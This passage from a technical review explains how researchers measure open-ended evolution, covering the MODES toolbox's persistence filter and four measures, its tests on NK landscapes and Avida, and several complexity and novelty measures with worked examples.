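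For a population of 200, this is 398 generations, and about half of that is the wait for the last two lines to meet. (The published paper calls 2*N* the median, but the 2018 preprint by Dolson and colleagues correctly calls it the average.)

The last wait varies widely between populations, so an average is not a safe cut-off. In a large population without selection, the chance that more than one lineage survives is about 87 per cent after *N* generations, 39 per cent after 2*N* and 5 per cent after 4*N*. Dolson and colleagues acknowledge that reliably filtering out neutral lineages might require an impractically long *t*. They rely on selection to shorten the wait, since the descendants of fitter organisms take over a population much faster than they would by chance. In most of their tests they set *t* equal to *N*.

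If *t* is long enough, the number of persistent organisms is informative in itself. If there is only one, it must be an ancestor of the whole later population. Finding several suggests that something is allowing different lineages to coexist, such as their use of different resources.

The choice of *t* also limits comparisons. A shorter *t* lets more genomes through, whatever the population is doing, so researchers have to use the same *t* relative to population size and count it in generations. Stronger selection lets fewer genomes through, so two systems with identical filters may differ in their scores partly because selection is stronger in one of them.

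### Informative sites

Two persistent genomes may differ only at positions that don't affect fitness. Counting them as distinct would make drift look like innovation, so MODES first reduces each genome to its informative sites. A site is informative if removing or replacing it changes fitness, though Dolson and colleagues count only sites where the change lowers fitness.

To find them, a researcher disables one position at a time and measures fitness again. For example, suppose a program of six instructions has a fitness of 10. Replacing each instruction in turn with one that does nothing gives the following results.

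| Instruction replaced | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness afterwards | 4 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 11 | 7 |
| Informative | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes |

The program has three informative sites. Instruction 5 isn't one of them, because replacing it improved the program. A second program that differs only at instruction 2 reduces to the same three sites, so MODES treats the two as a single component. In systems that don't assign fitness scores, researchers can use the average number of offspring over a lifetime instead.

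In some systems a researcher can delete the position, but in Avida that would cause errors. An Avida program may depend on the number of instructions between two others, so deleting one would also affect the instructions around it. Replacing the instruction with one that does nothing keeps the spacing intact.

Disabling positions one at a time also misses backups. If a program contains two copies of an essential instruction and needs only one, disabling either copy has no effect, and neither counts as informative. A robust program can therefore appear simpler than a fragile one that does the same job. Testing pairs of positions would catch this case, and a genome of 100 positions has only 4,950 pairs. Testing every combination of positions would take about 10^30 trials, so some interactions will go undetected.

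### The four measures

The formulas use three collections of components. *F* contains the components that passed the filter at the current time point, *F′* contains those that passed at the previous time point, and *S* contains all those that passed at any earlier time point.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Change | number of components in *F* that are not in *F′* |
| Novelty | number of components in *F* that are not in *S* |
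| Complexity | largest number of informative sites in any component in *F* |
| Ecology | −Σ *P*(*c*) log₂ *P*(*c*), where *P*(*c*) is the share of *F* that component *c* makes up |

Suppose eight organisms pass the filter at each of three time points. Between them they carry four different genomes, already reduced to informative sites.

| Genome | Informative sites | Carriers at time 1 | Carriers at time 2 | Carriers at time 3 |
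|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 7 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The measures then have these values:

| Measure | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Novelty | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Complexity | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Ecology | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

At time 1 there is no earlier record, so A and B count towards both change and novelty. At time 2, C is the only arrival. The loss of A doesn't affect change, which counts only arrivals.

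At time 3, mutation has produced A again, and D has appeared for the first time. Both were missing at time 2, so change is 2. Only D is new to the whole run, so novelty is 1. A population that kept switching between A and B would show change indefinitely, but its novelty would fall to zero once both genomes were recorded. A genome is recorded only when it passes the filter, so if D had arisen earlier and died out quickly, it would still count as novel at time 3.

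Complexity falls from 7 to 6 because C, the most complex genome, is no longer present. The measure uses the maximum, as the York report recommended. It counts informative sites, which is only one of several ways to measure complexity. Evolutionary activity statistics do not include a comparable measure.

Ecology is the Shannon entropy of the persistent genomes, a measure of diversity that increases with the number of types and with how evenly they share the population. At time 3 the shares are one half, one quarter and one quarter, which gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5. Ideally, Dolson and colleagues would trace each piece of information in the population to its origin and count the distinct pieces, but that would take too much computing in most systems, so they use entropy as a proxy.

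Dolson and colleagues regard novelty as equivalent to new activity and ecology as equivalent to diversity. They replace cumulative activity with change because they were not satisfied with Channon's switch from the mean to the median. If selection preserved 51 per cent of the components unchanged, the median would rise without limit, even if the remaining components came and went without lasting accumulation. Change would be low in such a population compared with the number of components, which would show that most of them were not changing.

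One drawback of the change metric is that it makes little sense to call it bounded or unbounded. For complexity and ecology, a researcher can fit curves to the data and check whether the best-fitting one has an upper limit.

### Tests on NK landscapes

Dolson and colleagues tested the measures on two well-understood systems. The simpler one was the NK landscape, a standard model in which each genome is a row of *N* bits. Each bit's contribution to fitness depends on its own value and the values of the next *K* bits, and the program chooses these contributions at random. A peak is a genome that changing a single bit cannot improve. The landscape is smooth with few peaks when *K* is low, and becomes more rugged, with more peaks, as *K* increases.

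The baseline runs used 20-bit genomes, *K* = 3 and a population of 200. Each bit had a 5 per cent chance of mutating, so genomes averaged about one mutation each. To choose a parent, the program picked two organisms at random and let the fitter one reproduce. Eight variants each changed one feature of this setup.

| Variant | Difference from the baseline |
|---|---|
| High K | *K* = 10 |
| High N | 100 bits, with 1 per cent mutation per bit |
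| Low mutation | 0.5 per cent per bit |
| High mutation | 10 per cent per bit |
| Small population | 20 organisms |
| Large population | 1,000 organisms |
| Oscillating environment | switches between two landscapes every 500 generations |
| Fitness sharing | organisms lose fitness if others are similar to them |

The baseline populations stagnated, as simple evolutionary algorithms usually do. Change was close to zero, and by the end all but one run had stopped producing novelty. In the oscillating environment, each switch caused a burst of change that soon faded as the population settled on a new peak.

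Three variants stood out at the end of the runs. The table gives each effect size as Glass's delta, the difference from the baseline average divided by the baseline's standard deviation. As a rough guide, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one. A dash means Dolson and colleagues reported no clear difference.

| Variant | Change | Novelty | Complexity | Ecology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High mutation | +0.80 | +0.30 | −2.6 | – |
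| Small population | +0.33 | – | −0.23 | – |
| Fitness sharing | +0.63 | – | – | +0.91 |

Fitness sharing was the only variant that rewarded organisms for being different, and the only one with high ecology. It kept the population changing but did not increase novelty. Genomes lost fitness whenever they became common, so populations probably kept returning to genomes they had already found, which counts as change but not as novelty.

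Only runs with a high mutation rate still produced novelty reliably at the end, and even in those it declined over time. This is expected, because there are only about a million possible 20-bit genomes, and most of them have low fitness.

Complexity rose until it reached the length of the genome, which was 20 in most variants and 100 in the variant with longer genomes. Complexity was lower in the variant with frequent mutation because mutations kept moving organisms off the fitness peaks. The measure is crude, since a genome on the lowest peak scores as high as one on the highest. On any peak, changing any one bit lowers fitness, so all 20 sites are informative.

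Some of these results depend on the settings. In the preprint, Dolson and colleagues randomised three bits at every birth and chose each parent as the fittest of 15 organisms instead of two. Novelty then continued to the end of the run in several more variants, including those with fitness sharing, longer genomes and a more rugged landscape. Fitness sharing reduced complexity in the preprint's runs, but in the published runs most populations with fitness sharing reached maximum complexity. The measures were the same apart from small refinements, so a claim such as "fitness sharing does not produce novelty" holds only for a particular set-up.

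### Tests in Avida

Avida is a harder test because its organisms are programs that copy themselves, and nobody assigns them a fitness score for doing so. A new copy overwrites an existing program, so programs that copy themselves quickly have an advantage. Each run began with one hand-written program that copied itself inefficiently and did nothing else. Dolson and colleagues let offspring land anywhere in the population instead of next to their parents, because mixing speeds up coalescence.

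Dolson and colleagues used two environments. In the empty environment, programs could gain an advantage only by copying themselves more efficiently. In the logic-9 environment, they could also get extra processor time by computing any of nine logic functions, such as AND and NOT. The researchers tested populations of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 in each environment and ran each combination 30 times.

In theory, the average change in the empty environment should be 1 or less if the filter works perfectly. All the programs there compete in the same way, so between two measurements either a better program takes over, which gives a change of 1, or the current one stays, which gives 0. With *t* equal to the population size, the results were statistically consistent with an average of 1, although single measurements were sometimes higher. A shorter *t* made the results much noisier, and a longer one improved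 them only slightly.

Change was somewhat higher in logic-9, and early in the runs it increased with population size. Dolson and colleagues had not expected this, because in logic-9, too, only one lineage can win in the long run. They concluded that *t* was too short for one lineage to eliminate the others. With nine functions to discover, several lineages could keep pace with one another for a long time. They considered this a benefit, since the measure then reflected that more was happening in logic-9. It also means that a change above 1 does not by itself show that lineages coexist stably.

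Novelty also declined over time in Avida, presumably because useful mutations became harder to find, but it declined more slowly than on the NK landscapes. The novelty and change curves were almost identical, so populations rarely returned to earlier genomes. This agrees with Michael Wiser's earlier finding that fitness in Avida keeps rising, since an old genome would have little chance against fitter descendants.

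Complexity differed most between the two environments. In the empty environment, it rose quickly, then fell and levelled off, because shorter, simpler programs copy themselves faster. In logic-9, it was still rising when the runs ended. Programs there also benefited from efficiency, but they needed more informative instructions to compute more functions. Ecology remained low in every Avida run, though slightly higher than on the NK landscapes, a difference Dolson and colleagues attributed to noise from the varying length of Avida generations.

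Overall, the measures responded as researchers familiar with the two systems would have expected. This is good evidence that the measures can detect the effect of a changed setting, but weaker evidence that they would detect open-ended evolution, because neither system is known to be open-ended and no test compared the persistence filter with a neutral shadow on the same run.

### Should a filter remove all drift?

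Channon argues that filtering by persistence alone is not an adequate substitute for using a shadow. A persistence filter checks only that descendants exist, whereas subtracting a shadow component by component is meant to remove lucky persistence from every statistic. Channon still considers the filter a promising step towards one that would exclude non-adaptive persistence without a shadow.

Coalescence theory supports the objection for the values of *t* that Dolson and colleagues used. In a large population without selection, about 2.4 organisms from any snapshot, on average, still have descendants *N* generations later. The filter would count all of them as persistent, although none had an advantage.

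Reducing genomes to informative sites removes part of the problem. Without selection, no position affects fitness, so every genome reduces to the same empty sequence and the population shows no change. But drift also occurs in populations under selection. When mutation is frequent, slightly harmful variants at informative sites can survive longer than *t*. Dolson and colleagues gave this as the reason novelty continued on the NK landscapes at the high mutation rate. More mutation had made it harder for populations to keep their adaptations, but someone who saw only the novelty score would conclude that it had made evolution more creative.

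Dolson and colleagues regard the incomplete filtering mainly as an advantage, because drift can be an important part of evolution. For example, an adaptation may require two mutations that are each useless or slightly harmful on their own. A population can reach it only if a lineage with one of them happens to survive until the other occurs. A filter that removed everything non-adaptive would discard that lineage before the second mutation occurred.

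They also acknowledge that MODES cannot distinguish a system that never adapted from one that adapted and then stopped, or bounded activity from Channon's subclass 3b, in which diversity is bounded but the activity of each component keeps growing. They suggest that researchers use the persistence filter and a shadow run in turn. All four measures work equally well with either.

How much the dispute matters depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know whether selection is producing the novelty needs a shadow, or a *t* several times larger than *N*. For comparing two versions of the same system, some leakage may be acceptable if it is about equal in both. It will not be equal if the versions differ in mutation rate or population size, because both affect drift.

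### Memory and computing time

The novelty measure uses the most memory because it requires a record of every component that has ever passed the filter. Dolson and colleagues reduce the memory needed with a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. For each genome, the program calculates several positions in the row and sets those bits to 1, so it doesn't have to store the genome itself. If the bits at a later genome's positions are all 1 already, the program treats that genome as a repeat.

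The only error this test can make is to classify a new genome as old, which happens when other genomes have already set all of its bits. Any resulting error in novelty is therefore an underestimate. With ten bits and seven positions per genome, a record of a million genomes takes up a little over a megabyte, and the test misclassifies about 0.8 per cent of new genomes.

Dolson and colleagues point out that such errors only make the measure more conservative. In a very long run, however, a record of fixed size fills up. If the same record holds two million genomes, it mistakes about 14 per cent of new ones for old ones, and measured novelty falls even if the population is producing new genomes at the same rate as before. Researchers have to make the record large enough for the whole run, or they could mistake a full record for a stalled population.

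The family tree would also grow without limit if the program kept all of it. The program can delete any branch with no living descendants. It can also delete any ancestor that died more than *t* generations ago, because the filter never uses older ancestors. In Avida, the average generation number of the population sometimes goes down, so the software keeps a second clock that only moves forward.

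Finding informative sites takes computing time instead of memory, since a genome of 100 positions needs 100 extra fitness tests. But the complexity measure requires these tests anyway, and the program only has to run them on genomes that pass the filter. A longer *t* reduces the computing time because fewer genomes pass. Dolson and colleagues published the toolbox as free C++ code and needed only minor changes to Avida to use it.

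### Uses outside the original tests

In *Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros (2018) used a preliminary version of the framework to study Chromaria, a simulated world of coloured circles. A circle can reproduce only after finding a part of the world that matches its own colours. It then settles there, which changes the colours that later circles encounter. Soros grouped the circles into species by their colour patterns and counted new species to measure change and novelty. She measured complexity by counting the elements in the network that controls each circle, and ecology by using the number of species and a series of pictures of the world.

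Soros tested three conditions that might be necessary for open-ended evolution. Organisms must meet some minimum requirement before they reproduce, new kinds of organisms must create new ways of meeting it, and individuals must decide for themselves how to interact with the world. Soros removed these conditions in control experiments and found strong evidence that Chromaria needed all three even for change and novelty. MODES is meant for experiments like this, in which a researcher alters one feature and sees which hallmark disappears. But the complexity scores of Chromaria and Avida are not comparable, because one counts network elements and the other counts informative sites.

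*MODES Analysis of Prediction Games* (Willkens and Pollack, 2023) applied the finished toolbox to the Linguistic Prediction Game, in which evolving players try to predict one another. Researchers had thought the game might be open-ended, but later work cast doubt on earlier hypotheses about it. The MODES results supported the earlier hypotheses about evolutionarily stable states, which are mixtures of strategies that a population returns to after a small disturbance. Willkens and Pollack found the underlying dynamics so subtle that analyzing them may require more sophisticated tools.

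*Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) cites the toolbox among earlier advances in defining open-ended evolution. The study tracks novelty, complexity and adaptation in DISHTINY, a simulation of digital multicellular organisms, and finds that they are only loosely connected. This supports the toolbox's use of separate scores, since a single combined score would hide cases where one hallmark grows and another doesn't.

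According to *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, MODES works only for specific systems, and some of its measures make sense only in Avida. The NK tests contradict the claim about Avida, because all four measures gave sensible results on plain bit strings. The broader criticism is stronger, because the standard procedure requires a record of descent, a meaningful generation length, and genomes whose positions a researcher can disable one by one. The fossil catalogues that Bedau and colleagues placed in class 3 provide none of these.

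Dolson and colleagues discuss Lenski's *E. coli* experiment to show that the measures can apply to living organisms. They argue that its populations show change, because fitness keeps rising, and novelty, because new variants repeatedly take over. Some populations also show ecology, because they contain strains that live on different resources, including substances that other strains release. Each population started from a single ancestor, so this diversity must have evolved during the experiment. Dolson and colleagues base their argument on published findings, not computed MODES scores. Complexity would be the hardest of the four to measure in bacteria, though they hope that large-scale genome sequencing will make it possible.

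## Measures of complexity

MODES measures complexity by counting informative sites. Researchers have proposed many other measures, and these can rank the same systems in opposite orders. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* notes that defining complexity in a way that works in every domain is still an open problem.

### Random strings and the shortest description

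The best-known measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string:

K(s) = min { |p| : U(p) = s },

where U is a fixed general-purpose computer, p is a program and |p| is its length in bits. Switching to a different computer changes K by no more than a constant, which matters little for long strings.

Compare these two strings of 32 digits:

01010101010101010101010101010101

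11010001101110010100111000010110

The instruction "write 01 sixteen times" describes a 32-digit string of repeated 01s. A string of the same length produced by tossing a coin probably has no shorter description than the string itself. At a million digits, the repetitive string still needs only a line of code, but the coin-toss string needs about a million bits.

Almost no strings can be compressed much. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs that are more than ten bits shorter, so fewer than one string in 1,000 can be shortened by more than ten bits. This makes Kolmogorov complexity a poor measure of evolution, because a population of random programs that do nothing would score higher than any evolved population. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2018), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, point out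 a related problem. By this measure, a trivial program that lists every string in order would count as open-ended, because the Kolmogorov complexity of its output keeps reaching new maximums.

No program can compute K for every string, so researchers usually run a compression program and take the size of the compressed file as an estimate. Apart from the fixed size of the decompression program, the estimate is never too low. It can be too high because a compressor finds only the kinds of regularity its designers built in, mostly repeated passages. For example, a pseudo-random number generator is a short program that can output a million digits from a small starting number. The digits have low Kolmogorov complexity, but an ordinary compressor finds no repetition in them, so the estimate is about as high as it would be for random digits.

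### Logical depth and sophistication

Two measures give low scores to both random and repetitive strings. Charles Bennett's logical depth is the time needed to produce a string from a description that is close to the shortest:

depth_b(s) = min { T(p) : U(p) = s and |p| ≤ K(s) + b },

where T(p) is the number of steps p takes and b is a small allowance. A program that contains a random string only has to print it, which is quick, and writing 01 over and over is quick too. A string is deep if it has a short description but takes a long calculation to produce.

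Moshe Koppel's sophistication divides a description into a program p, which captures the string's regularities, and data d, which supplies the rest. It measures only the program:

soph_c(s) = min { |p| : U(p, d) = s for some d, and |p| + |d| ≤ K(s) + c },

where p must halt on every input and c is again a small allowance. The description of a random string is nearly all data, so its sophistication is close to zero.

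The definitions of depth and sophistication both contain Kolmogorov complexity (K), so nobody can compute either measure in general. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) knew of no efficient way to estimate sophistication and devised their own measure in *Computational Life*. Depth and sophistication have been more useful in proofs, including results on undecidability, than in experiments.

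### Physical complexity

Another way to separate information from randomness is to compare many genomes from the same population. Selection removes most mutants at positions that matter, so those positions stay the same from genome to genome, while mutation scrambles the rest. Adami and Cerf, in *Physical Complexity of Symbolic Sequences*, used this to define physical complexity, the amount of information a genome contains about its environment. For a genome of ℓ sites, the usual estimate is

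C = ℓ − Σ H(i), with H(i) = −Σ p_j(i) log p_j(i),

where p_j(i) is the share of genomes that have letter j at site i. The base of the logarithm is the number of possible letters, which is four for DNA, so the entropy H(i) of a site runs from 0 to 1. Consider a population whose genomes have four sites.

| Site | Letters in the population | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A in every genome | 0 |
| 2 | half A, half G | 0.5 |
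| 3 | half C, a quarter A, a quarter T | 0.75 |
| 4 | all four letters equally common | 1 |

The entropies add up to 2.25, so the physical complexity is 4 − 2.25 = 1.75 sites, or 3.5 bits at two bits per site. A large population of random genomes would score about zero.

The complexity score always depends on the environment. *Evolution of Biological Complexity* (Adami, Ofria and Collier, 2000) gives the example of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that causes a pneumonia-like disease. Its complexity is a little under a million base pairs in the nasal passages but close to zero almost everywhere else, because it cannot survive there.

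Adami and colleagues tracked physical complexity in Avida, using 3,600 programs with a fixed length of 100 instructions. In one evolutionary step, between generations 2,991 and 3,194, complexity rose from about 49 to 55 instructions. They argued that such rises are inevitable in a large, asexual population in a fixed environment. Selection removes mutations that damage useful information because they lower fitness, so complexity can only stay level or increase once the population has settled. If the environment changes, genes can become useless and complexity can fall. Physical complexity also cannot exceed the length of the genome, and adding unused instructions doesn't raise it, although they leave room for later growth.

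The formula works only if the population has had time to settle. When a fitter program takes over, its useless instructions spread along with the useful ones. For a while, all genomes look alike even at sites that do nothing, and the score is too high. For the same reason, a population seeded with copies of a single program scores the full 100 at the start of a run, before anything has evolved.

*Evolution of complexity in RNA-like replicator systems* points out that mixing species causes the opposite error. Suppose two equally common species each have a perfectly uniform four-site genome, but with different letters at every site. Each scores 4 on its own. In a combined sample, every site has an entropy of 0.5, so the score drops to 2 even though the system contains more species. Scoring each species separately avoids this, but then a researcher has to decide where one species ends and another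 begins.

Interactions between sites are harder to handle because the formula treats each site separately. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, show that this can greatly overestimate the information created by selection. They consider a genome of 5 million nucleotides on an NK landscape in which every site affects every other. Starting from a random genome, evolution stops at a local peak after only about 17 beneficial mutations. As on any NK peak, every site is now informative, so counting two bits per site gives 10 million bits. But selection has altered only about one nucleotide in 300,000, and the rest are still random. Peck and Waxman propose instead to measure how much the theory of natural selection reduces uncertainty about which organisms will be found in a given environment.

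### Functional information

Functional information starts from what a thing does. The researcher names a function and a required level of performance, then asks what fraction F of all possible configurations performs at least that well:

I = −log₂ F.

If one configuration in 1,000 is good enough, I is about 10 bits. If every configuration is good enough, it is zero.

*Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (2007) illustrates functional information with ten-letter messages that would bring the fire brigade to a house on the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. FIREONMAIN would probably work, and so might some misspellings. If about 1,000 of the 26^10 possible messages work, the functional information is log₂(26^10 ÷ 1,000), or about 37 bits (the published figure is 36). The paper also reports results for RNA molecules that bind to GTP, a small molecule found in cells.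 Making the binding ten times stronger took about ten more bits, which means molecules that bind this strongly were about 1,000 times rarer.

To calculate F, a researcher has to know how well every possible configuration performs, or at least how well a large random sample does. In Avida, the study generated up to 10 million random programs at a time, and about one in 1,000 could perform at least one logical or arithmetic operation. But a sample of 10 million is unlikely to include an ability much rarer than one in 10 million, so researchers cannot use it to measure more than about 23 bits. Abilities that take a long time to evolve may be far rarer.

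Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, propose a general law that functional information increases wherever selection for a function acts on many different configurations. They concede that calculating it is not currently feasible for most complex evolving systems. Even when one solution is known, equally good ones may remain undiscovered. Because the measure requires a named function, it cannot measure an ability that nobody thought to name.

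### The assembly index and compression

The assembly index is the smallest number of joining steps needed to build an object from basic parts, when anything already built can be reused. The string 01010101 takes three steps: join 0 and 1, join two copies of 01, then join two copies of 0101. The string 00011101 takes six because it contains less repetition. Both strings have the same Shannon entropy, since each has four 0s and four 1s.

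For strings, the index equals the size of the smallest straight-line program, a set of rules in which each rule joins two existing pieces:

assembly index(s) = number of rules in the smallest straight-line program for s.

Finding such programs is a long-standing problem in data compression. Unlike computing Kolmogorov complexity, this problem is solvable in principle, but *Computational Complexity of Determining the Assembly Index* (2026) proves that it is NP-complete, so no known method is fast enough for long strings in general. Compression algorithms can estimate the index. Bieniawski (2026), in *Assembly Theory and the Smallest Grammar Problem*, tested eight of them on 408 strings. On binary strings chosen to be as hard to assemble as possible, the best algorithm overestimated the index by 4 per cent on average and the worst by about 20 per cent.

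Critics led by Hector Zenil argue that the assembly index is a form of compression and adds nothing to existing measures. *Assembly Spaces* (2026) replies that assembly theory and algorithmic complexity were developed for entirely different purposes and resemble each other only weakly, in that both look for a minimum. For strings, the index's equivalence to compression supports the critics. The index also shares Kolmogorov complexity's main fault of rating random strings as highly complex, because such strings contain little repetition and so take many steps to build.

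Assembly theory uses the number of copies of an object as well as its complexity. Chance may produce one complicated object, but many identical copies suggest that some process is selecting and reproducing it. Counting copies adds information that compression does not provide, but it would work equally well with a different measure of complexity. It is also less helpful in a population of self-copying programs, where drift alone can produce many copies of a useless program.

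### Novelty, complexity and adaptation in one lineage

The choice of complexity measure matters more because complexity does not always rise when a lineage adapts or produces something new. Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Ofria examined how the three are related in *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System*. In their simulation, DISHTINY, cells on a 120-by-120 grid collect resources and reproduce. They collect more if they form groups of up to 12, and their evolving programs control how the groups grow.

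The researchers ran 40 populations for 101 periods of three hours each, which they called stints, and chose one population for its unusual, asymmetrical groups. They took the most common genome of one lineage at the end of each stint and measured three things:

- **Novelty:** they watched videos of the groups and sorted them into ten body forms.
- **Complexity:** they counted each genome's critical instructions, the equivalent of informative sites in MODES. They also counted the inputs, outputs and messages on which fitness depended.
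- **Adaptation:** they made each genome compete 20 times against the lineage's population from the stint before. It counted as fitter if it won at least 18 times and less fit if it won no more than twice.

Novelty, complexity and adaptation sometimes increased together. At stint 45, for example, groups that had been horizontal bars began to grow vertically later in life. The number of critical instructions rose from 39 to 42, and fitness increased in every version of the test.

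At other times, the number of critical instructions, body form and fitness did not change together. At stint 12, critical instructions rose from 11 to 27 with no visible change in body form. One new form was less fit than its predecessors in every test. Another had fewer than 10 critical instructions, down from more than 30, but a genome with this form was clearly fitter than the population before it. Of the 100 genomes tested against the previous stint, 57 were fitter, 23 showed no clear difference and 20 were less fit.

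The two measures of complexity also gave conflicting results. The genome from stint 14 had more critical instructions than the one from stint 15 (43 versus 31) but depended on fewer inputs, outputs and messages (6 versus 17).

Some of the changes may be artefacts of the method. The number of critical instructions peaked at 48 around stint 39 and then declined, but the simulation had also slowed down, so later ten-minute competitions covered fewer steps and could have missed small effects on fitness. Fitness also depended on which other lineages were present. Four populations that did worse than their predecessors on their own did better alongside a second lineage from the same world. The study followed a single lineage that the researchers had picked for its appearance, so it cannot show how often the three diverge in general.

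### A sudden rise in a soup of random programs

Complexity rose abruptly in experiments by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each, in an extended version of the minimal programming language Brainfuck. In each round, or epoch, the computer joined random pairs of programs end to end, ran each pair as a single program, and separated them again. Each program could overwrite itself and its partner while the pair ran. Nothing in the system scored the programs or rewarded them for copying themselves.

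To detect self-copying programs, the researchers devised high-order entropy:

high-order entropy = Shannon entropy per byte − K ÷ n,

where n is the length of the whole soup in bytes. They estimated K with a standard compressor. The table shows how the measure behaves, using a program with a byte entropy of 4 bits as an example.

| Contents of the soup | Entropy per byte | Compressed bits per byte | High-order entropy |
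|---|---|---|---|
| Random bytes | 8 | about 8 | about 0 |
| Only zeros | 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Copies of one varied program | 4 | about 0 | about 4 |

When a self-copying program takes over, Kolmogorov complexity falls because the soup becomes repetitive, but high-order entropy rises.

Such a transition occurred within 16,000 epochs in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. The timing varied widely, with a few runs changing almost immediately. Once a copier is established, its numbers can grow exponentially, so it typically fills at least half the soup in a number of epochs proportional to the logarithm of the soup's size. On a two-dimensional grid, where programs could interact only with near neighbours, copiers spread more slowly, as a wave. How abrupt the transition is therefore depends partly on how well the soup is mixed.

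Agüera y Arcas and colleagues checked high-order entropy by giving every byte a unique label and tracking the labels as programs copied them. The soup began with about 8 million labels, and the number gradually fell to about 3 million if no transition occurred. During a transition, a few labels took over and the number collapsed suddenly, just as high-order entropy jumped. This agreement makes the experiment the clearest case of a complexity measure marking a sudden change in an evolving system.

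Further experiments tested whether chance at the start could explain the results. Only 3 of 1,000 runs underwent a transition within the first 128 epochs, so most copiers were not present from the beginning. Even when the researchers planted one working copier, it took over within 128 epochs in only 22 per cent of runs. Transitions were about as common without random mutation, and the researchers concluded that self-copying arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another.

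*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group at Google, complicates this conclusion. The team built a detector that tests programs directly for self-copying, so they could distinguish the appearance of the first copier from the takeover. In their version of the soup, the first copier appeared after an average of 5 million tested programs. Generating programs at random, with working instructions making up half of their bytes on average, took only 450,000. Copiers needed interaction between programs to spread, but interaction was not an especially good way to find them.

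Knierim and colleagues also blocked programs from building long sequences out of pieces they had copied earlier. Copiers still appeared but no longer took over. High-order entropy would have missed them, because it rises only once the soup contains many copies of a program. An alarm based on a rise in high-order entropy would therefore lag behind the appearance of the first copiers.

### Complexity and ability

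A lasting rise in physical complexity shows that selection is now protecting more of the genome, but not what the additional instructions do or whether the organism can do anything new. In Avida, the shortest program for subtraction has five instructions, but an unrelated method takes ten. A lineage that switched from the shorter method to the longer one could become more complex without gaining an ability. High-order entropy is even less specific, since copies of a useless program would score as high as copies of a working one with the same mix of bytes.

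Important abilities can also be very simple. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran similar experiments in a version of the programming language Forth, where a single one-byte instruction can copy itself into a neighbouring program. This instruction soon evolved into longer programs that copied themselves in full, and almost every run underwent a transition within 1,000 epochs.

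## Measures of novelty

A lineage can become more complex without producing anything new, so researchers also measure novelty directly. They compare each artefact (any product an observer can inspect, such as a program, an image or a behaviour) with what came before it. None of the measures below uses a neutral shadow, so a high score does not show that selection produced the novelty.

### Counting new types

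The simplest measure is a running count of types that have not appeared before. It needs only a rule for deciding when two artefacts are the same type. The MODES novelty count works this way, but includes only genomes that pass the persistence filter.

In many records the count follows a regular curve. Almost every word on the first page of a book is new, but repeats soon take over. In a long text, the number of distinct words D among the first N words grows roughly as

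D(N) ∝ N^γ, with γ between 0 and 1.

Under Heaps' law, the number of distinct words in a text grows roughly as a power of the text's length. The law is named after Harold Stanley Heaps, although Gustav Herdan found it earlier. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws* (2018) gives an exponent of about 0.45 for one text. *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (2013) applies the same count of distinct items to sequences of songs, wiki pages and tags.

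Suppose a run produces programs with an exponent of 0.5, so that D is the square root of N.

| Programs so far | Distinct types | Programs needed for the next new type |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | about 20 |
| 10,000 | 100 | about 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | about 2,000 |

The number of types, D, keeps rising, but doubling it takes four times as many programs, N. Any two rows give the exponent. Between the last two, D grew tenfold while N grew a hundredfold, so the exponent is log 10 ÷ log 100 = 0.5. An exponent of 1 would mean that new types keep arriving at a constant rate.

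N counts observations, not days. If this run doubled its total output of programs every day, the number of types would grow by about 41 per cent a day. A plot of new types per day would show novelty accelerating, even though each program was less likely to be new than the one before.

Heaps' law can also appear when a source invents nothing. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) derives the exponent from how common the types are. Rank the types from most to least common, and suppose that the type at rank R has a share proportional to R^−α, with α greater than 1. When type number D first appears, it has occurred once in N observations, so its share is 1/N. Setting D^−α proportional to 1/N gives

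D ∝ N^(1/α),

which is an exponent of 0.5 when α is 2. Nothing in this argument requires the source to change. A computer that drew words at random from a fixed, endless list with these shares would produce the same curve. The exponent alone therefore cannot distinguish a run that is inventing from one that is slowly revealing a fixed stock.

The Heaps' law exponent also does not capture differences in how new and repeated elements cluster into sequences, or "avalanches". In *Universalities in the Avalanche Dynamics of Novelties and Non-Novelties*, Santoro (2025) found that some real-world systems behaved like a single random process, but natural language looked like a mixture of several different processes.

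The result also depends on the unit counted. An English text runs out of new letters after 26, but there are 676 possible pairs of letters and 17,576 triplets. *The dynamics of higher-order novelties* (2023) therefore counts new pairs and triplets of consecutive elements as novelties and gives each its own exponent. A run that has stopped producing new instructions may still be producing new combinations of old ones. If the unit is a long string, a random generator almost never repeats itself, so its exponent is close to the maximum of 1.

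### Distance to an archive

A count gives a program that differs by one character the same credit as a program that works in an entirely new way. Distance measures grade the difference. The best known comes from novelty search, an evolutionary algorithm that picks parents for their novelty and ignores how well they do at the task. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, define the novelty of an individual x as

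ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)],

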